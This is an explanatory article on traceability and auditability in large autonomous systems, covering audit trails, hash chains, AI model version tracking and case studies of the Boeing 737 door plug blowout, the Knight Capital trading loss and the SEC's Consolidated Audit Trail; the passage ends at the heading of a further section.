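# Traceability and auditability of changes and computations in large autonomous systems

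## What traceability and auditability mean

Traceability is the ability to link a system's present state or behaviour to the changes, inputs and decisions that produced it. Auditability is the ability of someone other than the operator to check those links from records. Both have long mattered to engineers and accountants, and now come up in arguments about large autonomous systems, such as trading software, automated vehicles and AI models that work through long tasks with little supervision. Many people can change such a system, and it often acts faster than anyone can watch.

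When a large autonomous system fails, an investigator needs to know what changed before the failure, who approved the change, what the system did after the change, and whether the computation that ran was the one the operator declared.

Different questions about a system need different records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's own underwriters later call the recommended product unsuitable. To learn what had changed, the bank's reviewers need dated versions of the model, its instructions and its settings. To learn whether the risk committee agreed to the latest version, they also need a record of the decision, with a name, a date and any conditions. Only a record from the running system can show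 what the chatbot told this customer.

It is harder for an outsider to check whether the declared computation produced the answer, because all the records so far come from the bank or its supplier. A line reading "version 12" is some evidence that version 12 produced the answer, but software could write that line even if another version had run. The outsider would need evidence that ties the answer to the model itself.

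### Logs, audit trails and change control

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as little more than that. It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from its start to its result. An audit trail, then, is a log kept as evidence. It shows who did or approved what, when and why, and is protected against unnoticed alteration.

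NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter of its computer security handbook, recommends that each event record give the time, the user, the command and the result. It also recommends recording what the command acted on. An investigator learns far more from a record that a user tried to delete a log file than from one that shows only that the user typed "delete".

Change control is the procedure by which people propose, review, approve, install, check and record a change. The nearest official term is configuration control, which NIST's *configuration control* entry applies to hardware and documentation as well as software. A NIST security standard, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, describes the process more fully. People propose and justify a change, test it and review it, often with a board that must approve it. The process also covers unscheduled and unauthorised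 changes.

Software tools keep some of these records better than others. For *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) read the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models. Thirteen of the 20 general software-delivery platforms record by default who approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 platforms for models and agents. Several platforms record who requested a deployment but not who approved it.

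Azarang also separates tracing a change from judging whether the evidence justified it. In the paper's opening case, a release pipeline, which automatically tests software and then installs it, approved an AI system for release based on fourteen evidence records. The field for identifying the tested system was empty in all fourteen. The pipeline had tests, records and a gate that could have blocked the release, but its checks did not detect that nothing connected the test results to the released system.

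An operator can have excellent traceability but no auditability if it never shares its records with outsiders. Auditability without traceability is rare, because an outsider cannot check links that nobody recorded.

### Preventing, detecting, explaining

How useful a record is depends on when someone uses it. If the installation software refuses any change that lacks an approval, the approval record helps prevent failures. Someone who watches the log as it grows may detect a failure in time to limit it. If nobody opens the log until the damage is done, it can only help explain what happened. The NIST handbook compares this last use to an insurance policy, and warns that even a well-planned audit trail has limited value without timely review.

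Records can also deter harm. According to the handbook, people are less likely to get around a security policy when they know a log will capture their actions. This is plausible, but the handbook doesn't measure the effect, which depends on the actor being a person with something to lose.

Some computer scientists have gone further and made explanation the main defence. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes an influential proposal by Weitzner and colleagues to make leaks of personal data easy to trace and leave the law to punish whoever was responsible, instead of relying on the usual approach of preventing unauthorised access. This makes sense for harms that a court can punish or compensate, but it is a poor approach when nobody can undo the harm.

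### Hashes and hash chains

All of this assumes that nobody has secretly edited the record. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the example of a laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and the scientist dates each entry and leaves no page blank, so a later insertion tends to leave marks. But anyone with access to a digital file can change it without leaving a visible mark.

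Their remedy relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and if the data change, so does the hash. Haber and Stornetta require that the hash function be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

A hash chain applies this to a whole log. For each new entry, the software combines the entry's text with the hash stored with the previous entry, hashes the result, and stores that hash beside the new entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. To check the log, a program recomputes each hash from the first entry onward and compares it with the stored one.

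Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the mechanism. In this example, a delivery company logs the speed limit, in kilometres per hour, that its staff set for an automated van. The toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the speed in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0. After a crash at noon, someone changes the 90 in the second entry to 50 to make it look as if the limit had been lower.

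| Original entry | Original stored hash | Recomputed hash once entry 2 reads 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, limit 40 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 11:00, limit 90 | 3 × 40 + 90 = 210, keep 10 | 3 × 40 + 50 = 170, keep 70 |
| 15:00, limit 55 | 3 × 10 + 55 = 85 | 3 × 70 + 55 = 265, keep 65 |

The first entry passes, but the second fails because the checker computes 70 and the stored hash is 10. If the forger also replaces the stored 10 with 70, the second entry passes but the third fails, because the checker computes 65 and the stored hash is 85. To hide one change, the forger has to recompute every hash after it.

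The forger can defeat the toy function by also changing the last speed from 55 to 75. The sum is then 3 × 70 + 75 = 285, and the final hash is 85 again. Cryptographers call such a match a collision, and Haber and Stornetta's requirement is meant to rule out collisions in real hash functions.

### What a hash chain cannot do

The owner of the log can recompute the remaining hashes too. Once the forger has also replaced 85 with 65, the whole chain passes the check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the other two still form a valid chain. Only someone outside the company who had written down the 85 could detect either change. Haber and Stornetta recognized that the remaining way to defeat their scheme was to fabricate a whole chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) later stated the general principle that, to show a document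 existed before a given moment, someone must cause an event, based on the document, that other people can observe. The company could do this by sending the latest hash to a regulator every evening.

The basic form of Ojewale and colleagues' software has the same limit. It chains entries with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and its checker reads only the log file, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can produce a log that passes the check. Their wider design therefore allows for signatures and outside time-stamping services.

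Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that the log's keeper may be dishonest. The keeper signs and publishes a new hash after every event, and outside auditors demand proof that each published hash is consistent with the earlier ones. The auditors must also compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest keeper could show different histories to different people. These checks need to be efficient because tampering is detected only if someone examines the log. Arranging the hashes in a tree reduces the proof that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events from about 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

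More efficient checking does not help if a record was wrong or missing to begin with. If the 11:00 change had never reached the van's log, the chain would hold two entries, with hashes of 40 and 75, and no sign of a gap. If a technician had set the van to 90 and typed 50, the chain would preserve the false 50 just as it would a true one. Schneier and Kelsey describe the same limit for break-ins in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their method protects the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took control, but afterward the attacker can make the machine write anything. They also say that cryptography cannot stop someone from deleting entries, and that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, or a paper printout.

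Even a complete and accurate log shows only the order of events, not their causes. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal. The bank in their example would know which version was live on the day of the bad advice, but would still have to work out why the chatbot gave it.

### What can change in an AI system

An AI model here is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Inference is running the trained model to get an output. The company that operates the model usually also gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before any user's message. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. A transcript is the stored record of one run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

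Someone who wants to know why such a system behaves differently today than it did last week has at least five places to look:

- the weights, which change when the developer trains the model further or stores its numbers at lower precision to save money;
- the system prompt, where a new sentence can alter answers while the weights stay exactly as they were;
- the tools and the sources of information that the model can consult;
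- the serving code around the model, including filters that block some requests or answers and routing rules that decide which model handles a request;
- the permissions, meaning which files, accounts and networks the system may reach, and who may alter any of the other parts.

Much of this list follows *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how openly AI companies report changes to models already in use. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules apply mainly to a model's weights, while many of the changes happen in the layers around them. A model's name also doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept one model name in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

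Abraham and Bucknall asked whether an outsider could confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the developer's published safety tests. This was not possible for any of the nine developers they examined. Anthropic came closest because it names the fixed version it tested, but customers still have to take the company's word that this version produced a given reply. The study used public documents and ordinary customer access, so its result concerns auditability, and the companies' internal traceability may be much better.

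Azarang's survey of 47 platforms found that none records by default a single hash covering the model version, instructions, tools and other settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents do keep numbered versions of all or most of that set, but what a version number refers to can change. On Vercel, for example, a customer's routing rules can switch which model answers while the deployment keeps its identity. Azarang considers an ordinary hash of the source code enough if a team fixes every part in advance and keeps the instructions with the code.

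A hash of the full set would be an improvement. Abraham and Bucknall note that one hosting company, Replicate, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. The customer must still trust that the host's machines ran what the hash identifies. Separate work on verifiable computation, including zero-knowledge proofs, aims to let customers check this.

### Three claims about safety

There are three possible answers to how much traceability and auditability matter for safety, and the same accident can support one and refute another.

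Traceability may be necessary for keeping a large autonomous system safe. An accident that happened because nobody could trace a change would support this without proving it, and a system with poor records and a long safe history would count against it. A bolder claim is that complete records and verified computation are sufficient to make a system safe. A single serious failure in such a system would refute that. Or traceability may be merely useful. It would then shorten investigations, deter some misconduct and help engineers prevent repeat failures, but safety would depend on other things, such as sound design or a person with the power to stop the system.

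Choosing between these requires asking what a better record would have changed in each failure. In some cases, a missing entry would have blocked the next step and prevented the harm. In others, a better record would only have helped investigators reach the same findings sooner.

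## The Boeing 737 door plug: a repair with no record

On 5 January 2024, six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the left side of the cabin at about 14,800 feet. The Boeing 737-9 had been in service for eight weeks. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to a repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Someone opened the panel so that other workers could reach some rivets, and someone closed it without the four bolts that secure it. Boeing's rules required a record of the opening, but nobody has found one.

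The panel is a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines need for an extra emergency exit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) explains how it came loose. Twelve stops along the plug's edges sit behind matching stops on the fuselage, which keep the plug from moving outward. To open the plug, a mechanic removes the four bolts and lifts it clear of the stops. With the bolts gone, vibration and flexing during ordinary flights probably raised the plug a fraction of an inch at a time. According to a Boeing engineering review, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held it down.

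### How a removal record works

Boeing workers build each aircraft from installation plans, which are lists of steps that they and quality inspectors sign in a web-based production system. If someone finds a fault, staff enter a record of it and a repair order. Both are linked to the plan, which stays open until the repair is signed off.

A removal record is for taking apart something that has already passed inspection. The door plug had already passed inspection when it reached Renton. Spirit AeroSystems, which builds 737 fuselages for Boeing, had closed it with all four bolts on 28 July 2023.

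The person removing a part usually creates the record, and should do so before starting. The record cancels the earlier quality acceptance. It lists every step needed to restore the part and whether a mechanic, an inspector or both must sign for each one. A quality inspector signs last. For the plug, the steps would have included refitting the bolts with their washers, nuts and pins.

Without a removal record, the July acceptance remained in effect, and the system showed a finished plug that needed no inspection. The software could not detect that the plug was open, so the safeguard depended on a worker recording the removal.

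### From the rivets to the missing bolts

| September 2023 | What happened | Where people recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets beside the plug | Production system, and a separate tracker for requests |
| 6 | Spirit's contractors sign that they replaced the rivets; Boeing's inspectors disagree | Production system |
| 17 | Managers discuss opening the plug | Tracker |
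| 18 | Someone opens the plug | Tracker, but no removal record |
| 19 | Someone closes the plug without its bolts | A photograph in employees' text messages |
| 20 | An inspector signs off the plan that included the rivet repair | Production system |

The rivet dispute shows how an open record can help inspectors catch an error. A Spirit contract mechanic and a contract inspector had both signed for a repair that never took place. Boeing's inspectors found the same day that the rivets were "just painted over", because they knew from the repair order what to check. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. The missing bolts were far more dangerous, but the records had no entry that would have led anyone to look for them.

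The inspector who signed on 20 September told the NTSB that she had checked the signatures for the rivet work and not looked at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug.

Workers also made an error with the "short stamp", which Boeing uses to mark work as partly complete. They applied it to the plan in a way that did not show which checks around the plug they would need to repeat after the rivet repair. Those checks did not mention the bolts, but they included looking for open holes. The NTSB concluded that correct stamping might have given someone a chance to notice that the bolts were missing.

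### Divided work and separate records

Spirit had to fix the rivets, but its staff in Renton could not remove finished parts to reach them. Only Boeing's door team could open or close a plug, and that team worked the first shift, Monday to Friday. Someone closed the plug during the second shift on a Tuesday, when no door team member was on duty. Boeing's senior vice president of quality testified that a door team member could have stayed late, or the job could have waited until morning.

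Information about the work was also split between the production records and the tracker, which Boeing's staff used to ask for help and to alert managers to delays. Spirit's staff had no access to the tracker. On the evening of 17 September, an entry about access to the rivets ended with "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." At seven the next morning, another entry reported that a mechanic was opening the "door". The reminder was correct, but a tracker entry could not hold up the work as an open removal record could.

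The word "door" also caused confusion. The door team lead on duty said his manager had asked him to open a "mid door", which he took to mean a door with a handle. When he learned that it was probably a plug, he told the manager that opening one would take special tools. He later told investigators that he didn't have those tools and had never opened a plug, and that his crew had not opened this one.

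The NTSB reconstructed these events from emails, texts, timecards, badge logs and photographs. The clearest evidence is a picture that an employee sent at about 18:39 on 19 September, during a discussion about refitting the cabin interior. It shows the plug closed, with three of its four bolt positions visible and empty. Boeing had already deleted its factory video, which it kept for only 30 days, and the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the flight.

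No one who gave a statement or an interview said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. The door team lead felt he faced reprisals as Boeing looked for the people involved, and the NTSB noted that fear of reprisals discourages witnesses from talking. A removal record made at the time would not have depended on anyone's willingness to speak months later.

### A rare job for a less experienced workforce

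Boeing's door team had 24 people. The one who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave on 18 and 19 September. The NTSB interviewed four of his colleagues, who each had less than two years of such experience and had never opened a plug.

Workers at Renton had few chances to learn how to open or remove a door plug. The factory was building at least 30 aircraft a month, but its staff recorded opening or removing plugs on only six aircraft from the start of 2022 until this one. New door workers learned mainly by shadowing colleagues. Boeing required no task list, grading or documentation for this training, so a manager could not look up who knew how to handle a plug.

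The wider workforce had also become less experienced. Boeing cut production after two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and lost experienced workers during the pandemic. When it raised output again in 2022, many of the people it hired had never worked in manufacturing. The manager of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% a decade earlier to 25 or 30%. Boeing did not formally assess the risks of this change.

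### Ten years of warnings

Boeing already knew that its staff had trouble recording removals. It substantively revised its instruction for recording them 11 times between 2013 and 2023. By the time of the repair, the document was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than directions about when to make a record. From 2018 to 2023 it was involved in 16 regulatory compliance cases, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction from 2020 to 2023. One alert, a reminder of when a removal needs documentation, went out eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

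The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors conducted 76 audits at Renton and listed 68 alleged violations. None referred to the removal instruction, although FAA staff had been working with Boeing on the 16 cases. The NTSB concluded that the agency's systems could not identify a recurring fault in one manufacturing process. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* adds that the FAA had no clear standards for what its audits should cover. The agency also usually destroyed its enforcement records after five years. It therefore could not readily trace a new finding back to earlier ones.

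### Was training the real cause?

The official finding supports the view that the accident was about training. The NTSB titled its news release *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). A worker who knew door plugs well would have refitted the bolts with or without paperwork, and would probably have made the record too.

But according to the full probable cause, Boeing had failed to ensure through training that workers could consistently follow the removal process, which existed to document the removed bolts and make sure someone put them back. Boeing's production staff had taken a general course on the process in the years when the company assigned it, including 2020 and 2022. All five door team members interviewed had made removal records before, but most lacked experience with plugs. Good training alone would not have shown an inspector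 on Wednesday what somebody had removed on Monday.

In a statement attached to the report, board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if staff had documented this removal and refitted the bolts. The signature of 20 September gives some reason to agree, since an inspector who checks only other people's signatures will miss a false one. A removal record would probably have prevented this accident, because it would have listed the bolts and called for an inspection of the plug itself, but it would not have made up for weak inspections elsewhere in the factory.

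### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a scholar of organisations and former US Army officer, examines how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. His theory is that local practice had slowly moved away from written procedure, a process he called "practical drift".

Planners write rules for situations in which several groups depend closely on one another. Such situations are rare, so the rules can seem like wasted effort in daily work, and each group adapts them to its own job. These shortcuts usually do no harm. But when the groups do depend on one another, each assumes that the others have been following the rules.

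Factory work divided among several teams creates the same incentives. A mechanic has to spend time writing a removal record, but the person who benefits is an inspector on another shift. If the mechanic skips the record but closes the panel properly, nothing bad happens and nobody finds out. Schedule pressure makes the time harder to spare without making the benefit any easier to see. At Renton the aircraft kept moving down the line with its rivets still unrepaired, and by 17 September it had reached the last of ten positions. Staff had escalated the delay to more senior managers twice in four days.

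Some of the findings fit this account well. Workers installed insulation before finishing the inspection that should have come first, and the final signature of 20 September went against Boeing's training. Internal audits on several production lines had found unauthorised removals.

Drift explains the door plug less well. Boeing's files contained 62 earlier cases of staff opening or removing a plug, and all 62 had removal records. That count comes from paperwork, so it would not include an opening that nobody recorded. Inspections after the accident found the bolts in place on every other aircraft checked, but they could not have detected an unrecorded opening if staff had closed the plug correctly. Drift also implies that people once followed the rule, but the NTSB's account of the removal instruction begins in 2013, when problems already existed. The evidence points more towards a rare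 job done by people with no experience of it.

It is uncertain whether schedule pressure played a part. Funk (2025), in *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off*, reported that workers told investigators they felt pushed to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. According to the NTSB's report, however, several of the workers interviewed mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none described pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The board planned a wider staff survey for October 2024, but a seven-week strike intervened, and the board then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023.

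### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time, and processes are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. If the door plug failure were an accident of this kind, better records would have been of limited use, since nobody could have known beforehand what to write down.

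The findings mostly count against that reading. Boeing had foreseen that someone might fail to restore a removed part and had written a procedure to prevent it. There was also plenty of time to step in, since the plug could have stayed open overnight and six weeks passed between its closure and the aircraft's delivery. Perrow himself classed most manufacturing as loosely coupled. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in the board's news release that the deficiencies should have been evident and the accident preventable.

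Perrow's warning that safety measures can add complexity fits this case better. A Boeing executive told investigators that the company tended to respond to failures by adding to the removal instruction, which became harder to use as it grew.

### What has changed since

The NTSB made 19 new recommendations, 11 to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It asked Boeing for clearer guidance on removals, recurrent training and a documented on-the-job training programme. It asked the FAA to track recurring faults and to keep its old enforcement and audit records.

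Boeing began making changes before the report came out. In June 2024 it revised the removal instruction, and it now lets only staff with extra training create a removal record. These changes may improve the records, but someone could still remove a bolt without recording it. New door workers must watch each task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision. If key work is unfinished, staff must now assess the risk and have a plan to manage it before the aircraft moves to the next position.

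A redesign of the plug would protect the aircraft even if nobody recorded the work. It adds devices that hold the plug down when the bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the wall panels until those devices are engaged. Lanyards keep removed bolts hanging in view. FlightGlobal (2025) reported in June that Boeing expected to install the new design on new aircraft in 2026 and then issue instructions for refitting those already in service.

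Boeing (2025) says that reports through its confidential Speak Up channel rose 220% from 2023 to 2024. The rise could mean that employees trust the channel more, are seeing more problems, or both.

In July 2026 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month comparison in which Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's had similar findings. These checks come at the end of production, when a finished wall panel would probably hide the bolts behind it from both groups. The FAA says it will also keep auditing the production lines. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 line.

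## Knight Capital: a software change that missed one server

In about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, New Jersey, traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. The trades cost the firm more than $460 million. Fourteen months later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, the immediate cause was that a technician had copied new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

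### Old code and a reused setting

The eight servers ran a router, a program that takes customers' orders and sends them to stock exchanges. If an exchange has too few shares available to fill an order at once, the router sends several smaller orders until the customer has the full amount. One part of the program, called Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete.

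Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 staff moved the counting step to another place in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders past the point where it should have stopped, a fault that stayed hidden for seven years.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a trading programme for individual investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. To take part, Knight wrote new code that it intended to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that came with each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but activated Power Peg on a server with the old code.

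Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over several days. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

### The morning of 1 August

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The new code should have removed Power Peg from every server, so the name was a clue that one of them still had the old version. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened, either.

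At 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders for each customer order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and the screen's figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

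While the technology team looked for the fault, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders with the flag set to "yes" kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC's order gives no clock time or reason for this step. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but it helps only if the older version can safely handle incoming orders.

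The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second. The $460 million loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

Knight's trades also changed the prices that other investors got, some for the better and some for the worse. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

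The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days (Associated Press, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, 2013). Getco, a rival that had helped to rescue the firm, merged with it the year after the losses.

### What change control was missing

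The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses. The group responsible for the router had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

Knight also had no written rule for dealing with unused code on live servers. An inventory of what ran on each server would have shown, before the market opened, which one still had Power Peg. During the crisis, staff could have used it to find and disconnect that server instead of changing the other seven.

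Knight kept an inventory of its risk controls. Compliance staff confirmed that the listed controls worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of Knight's systems left out important trading groups for months. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the required annual certification based on this description, although staff were still adding key systems to it.

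Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One safeguard limited order prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it.

By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block on new orders at the $2 million limit would have taken effect within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

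A reliable automatic limit would have kept the loss small even if nobody knew that the eighth server was different, which suggests that traceability wasn't necessary to avoid the disaster. A record of what ran on each server was another way to prevent it. Even with a limit, Knight would have needed to trace the fault before it could safely start trading again.

An earlier error had given Knight a reason to review its controls more broadly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders.

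### Comparing eight servers by their hashes

Comparing hashes is a quick way to check that every server has the same code. The toy hash from the delivery van example can illustrate this. It starts at 0, and for each number in turn it multiplies the current value by 3, adds the number and keeps the last two digits.

Suppose the router consists of three files, represented by the numbers 12, 40 and 7 in the old version. The new version changes the second number to 58.

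- **Old version:** 12, then 3 × 12 + 40 = 76, then 3 × 76 + 7 = 235, which leaves 35.
- **New version:** 12, then 3 × 12 + 58 = 94, then 3 × 94 + 7 = 289, which leaves 89.

Knight's staff would record 89 as the approved hash and compare it with each server's hash before the market opened. The last row of the table assumes that removing the new code restored the old version exactly.

| Moment | Servers 1 to 7 | Server 8 | Servers that differ from the approved 89 |
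|---|---|---|---|
| Before the market opens | 89 | 35 | Server 8 |
| After the attempted fix | 35 | 35 | All eight |

Before the market opened, comparing the servers either with one another or with the approved hash would have exposed the eighth server. After the attempted fix, all eight servers matched one another, so only a comparison with the approved hash would have revealed the problem.

The check also needs a record of which version each server should have on a given day, because Knight installed the code in stages and some differences between servers were normal for a few days. Matching hashes also do not show that the code is sound. If all eight servers had the same old version between 2005 and July 2012, their hashes would have matched even though Power Peg was defective. Knight needed to test the code to find the defect.

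### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Two weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring US exchanges to build a single record of orders across the country's stock and options markets. Regulators had previously pieced together order histories from separate sources, which was slow and prone to error. The new record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), took twelve years to complete. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works and asks whether regulators still need it in this form.

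For each order, exchanges and brokers report when a firm created or received it, where the firm sent it, and any change, cancellation or trade. Each event gets an identifier as the order passes between firms. The central database links these identifiers under a single code, so a regulator can follow the order from the first broker to the final trade.

An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades. It therefore omits cancelled orders, which matter in investigations of "spoofing", where a trader tries to mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders they mean to cancel.

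Because the reports come from many firms, the firms' clocks have to agree closely. In November 2026 the SEC proposed federal standards for this, which Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) summarises. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, but clocks used only for manual orders and for reports that allocate shares to accounts could be off by up to a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

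Even under the stricter limit, two firms' clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds if one ran 50 milliseconds fast and the other 50 milliseconds slow. Knight averaged about 150 trades in that time, so timestamps alone could not always show which of two events at different firms came first. Links between order identifiers help where an order passed from one firm to the other.

### Cost, privacy and control

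In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and their 2026 budget is about $156 million. The budgets exceed the estimate partly because the database is far larger than planned. The original design allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events.

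Exchanges and brokers pay these costs, and they have fought over how to divide them. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the funding plan after the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). The court objected mainly that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under a temporary plan, the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. Brokers' payments are due to end after March 2028.

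The SEC also approved changes in March 2026 that cut costs by shortening how long the CAT must store data and reducing some of the processing, as reported in XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). These savings may be sensible, but they could leave less evidence for an investigation that starts late.

Privacy objections have also changed what the CAT records. The American Securities Association, an industry group, has called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In 2025 it extended this to Americans' names and addresses, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete older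 personal data. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code, but they must ask brokers for the name. This slows an investigation a little and makes a stolen copy of the database less harmful to investors.

Brokers also object to the exchanges' control of the system. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, blames the cost overruns on flaws in funding and governance. In August 2026, the SEC's chairman announced a plan for the agency to take over the CAT. He said in the statement, carried by Markets Media, that the transition would likely end no earlier than late 2027.

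The formal proposal followed on 20 November. It would put the SEC in charge and ask Congress for funding, and exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. Randall reports that it is meant to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Would a market-wide record have stopped Knight?

The CAT would not have prevented the failure, because it cannot block orders and only records them after firms send them. Regulators use it to look for misconduct, investigate and reconstruct events. Even if they had watched the records live, every ten minutes they spent identifying Knight and contacting its staff would have cost the firm about $100 million on average.

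With the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), investigators could have seen 212 customer orders, each followed by thousands of trades, and more easily worked out which other investors had traded at distorted prices. But the CAT contains no information about the software on a broker's servers. To find the missed server, the SEC had to examine Knight itself, which it did years before the CAT was complete. A market-wide record is more useful when the cause lies in how several firms' orders interacted, because no single firm's records would then be enough.

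Nobody at Knight intended these trades, so fear of investigation, which may discourage a trader from spoofing, would have done little to prevent them. The more relevant safeguard was the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop mistaken orders before they reach the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including how it installed new code.

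## Accident recorders in aircraft and automated vehicles

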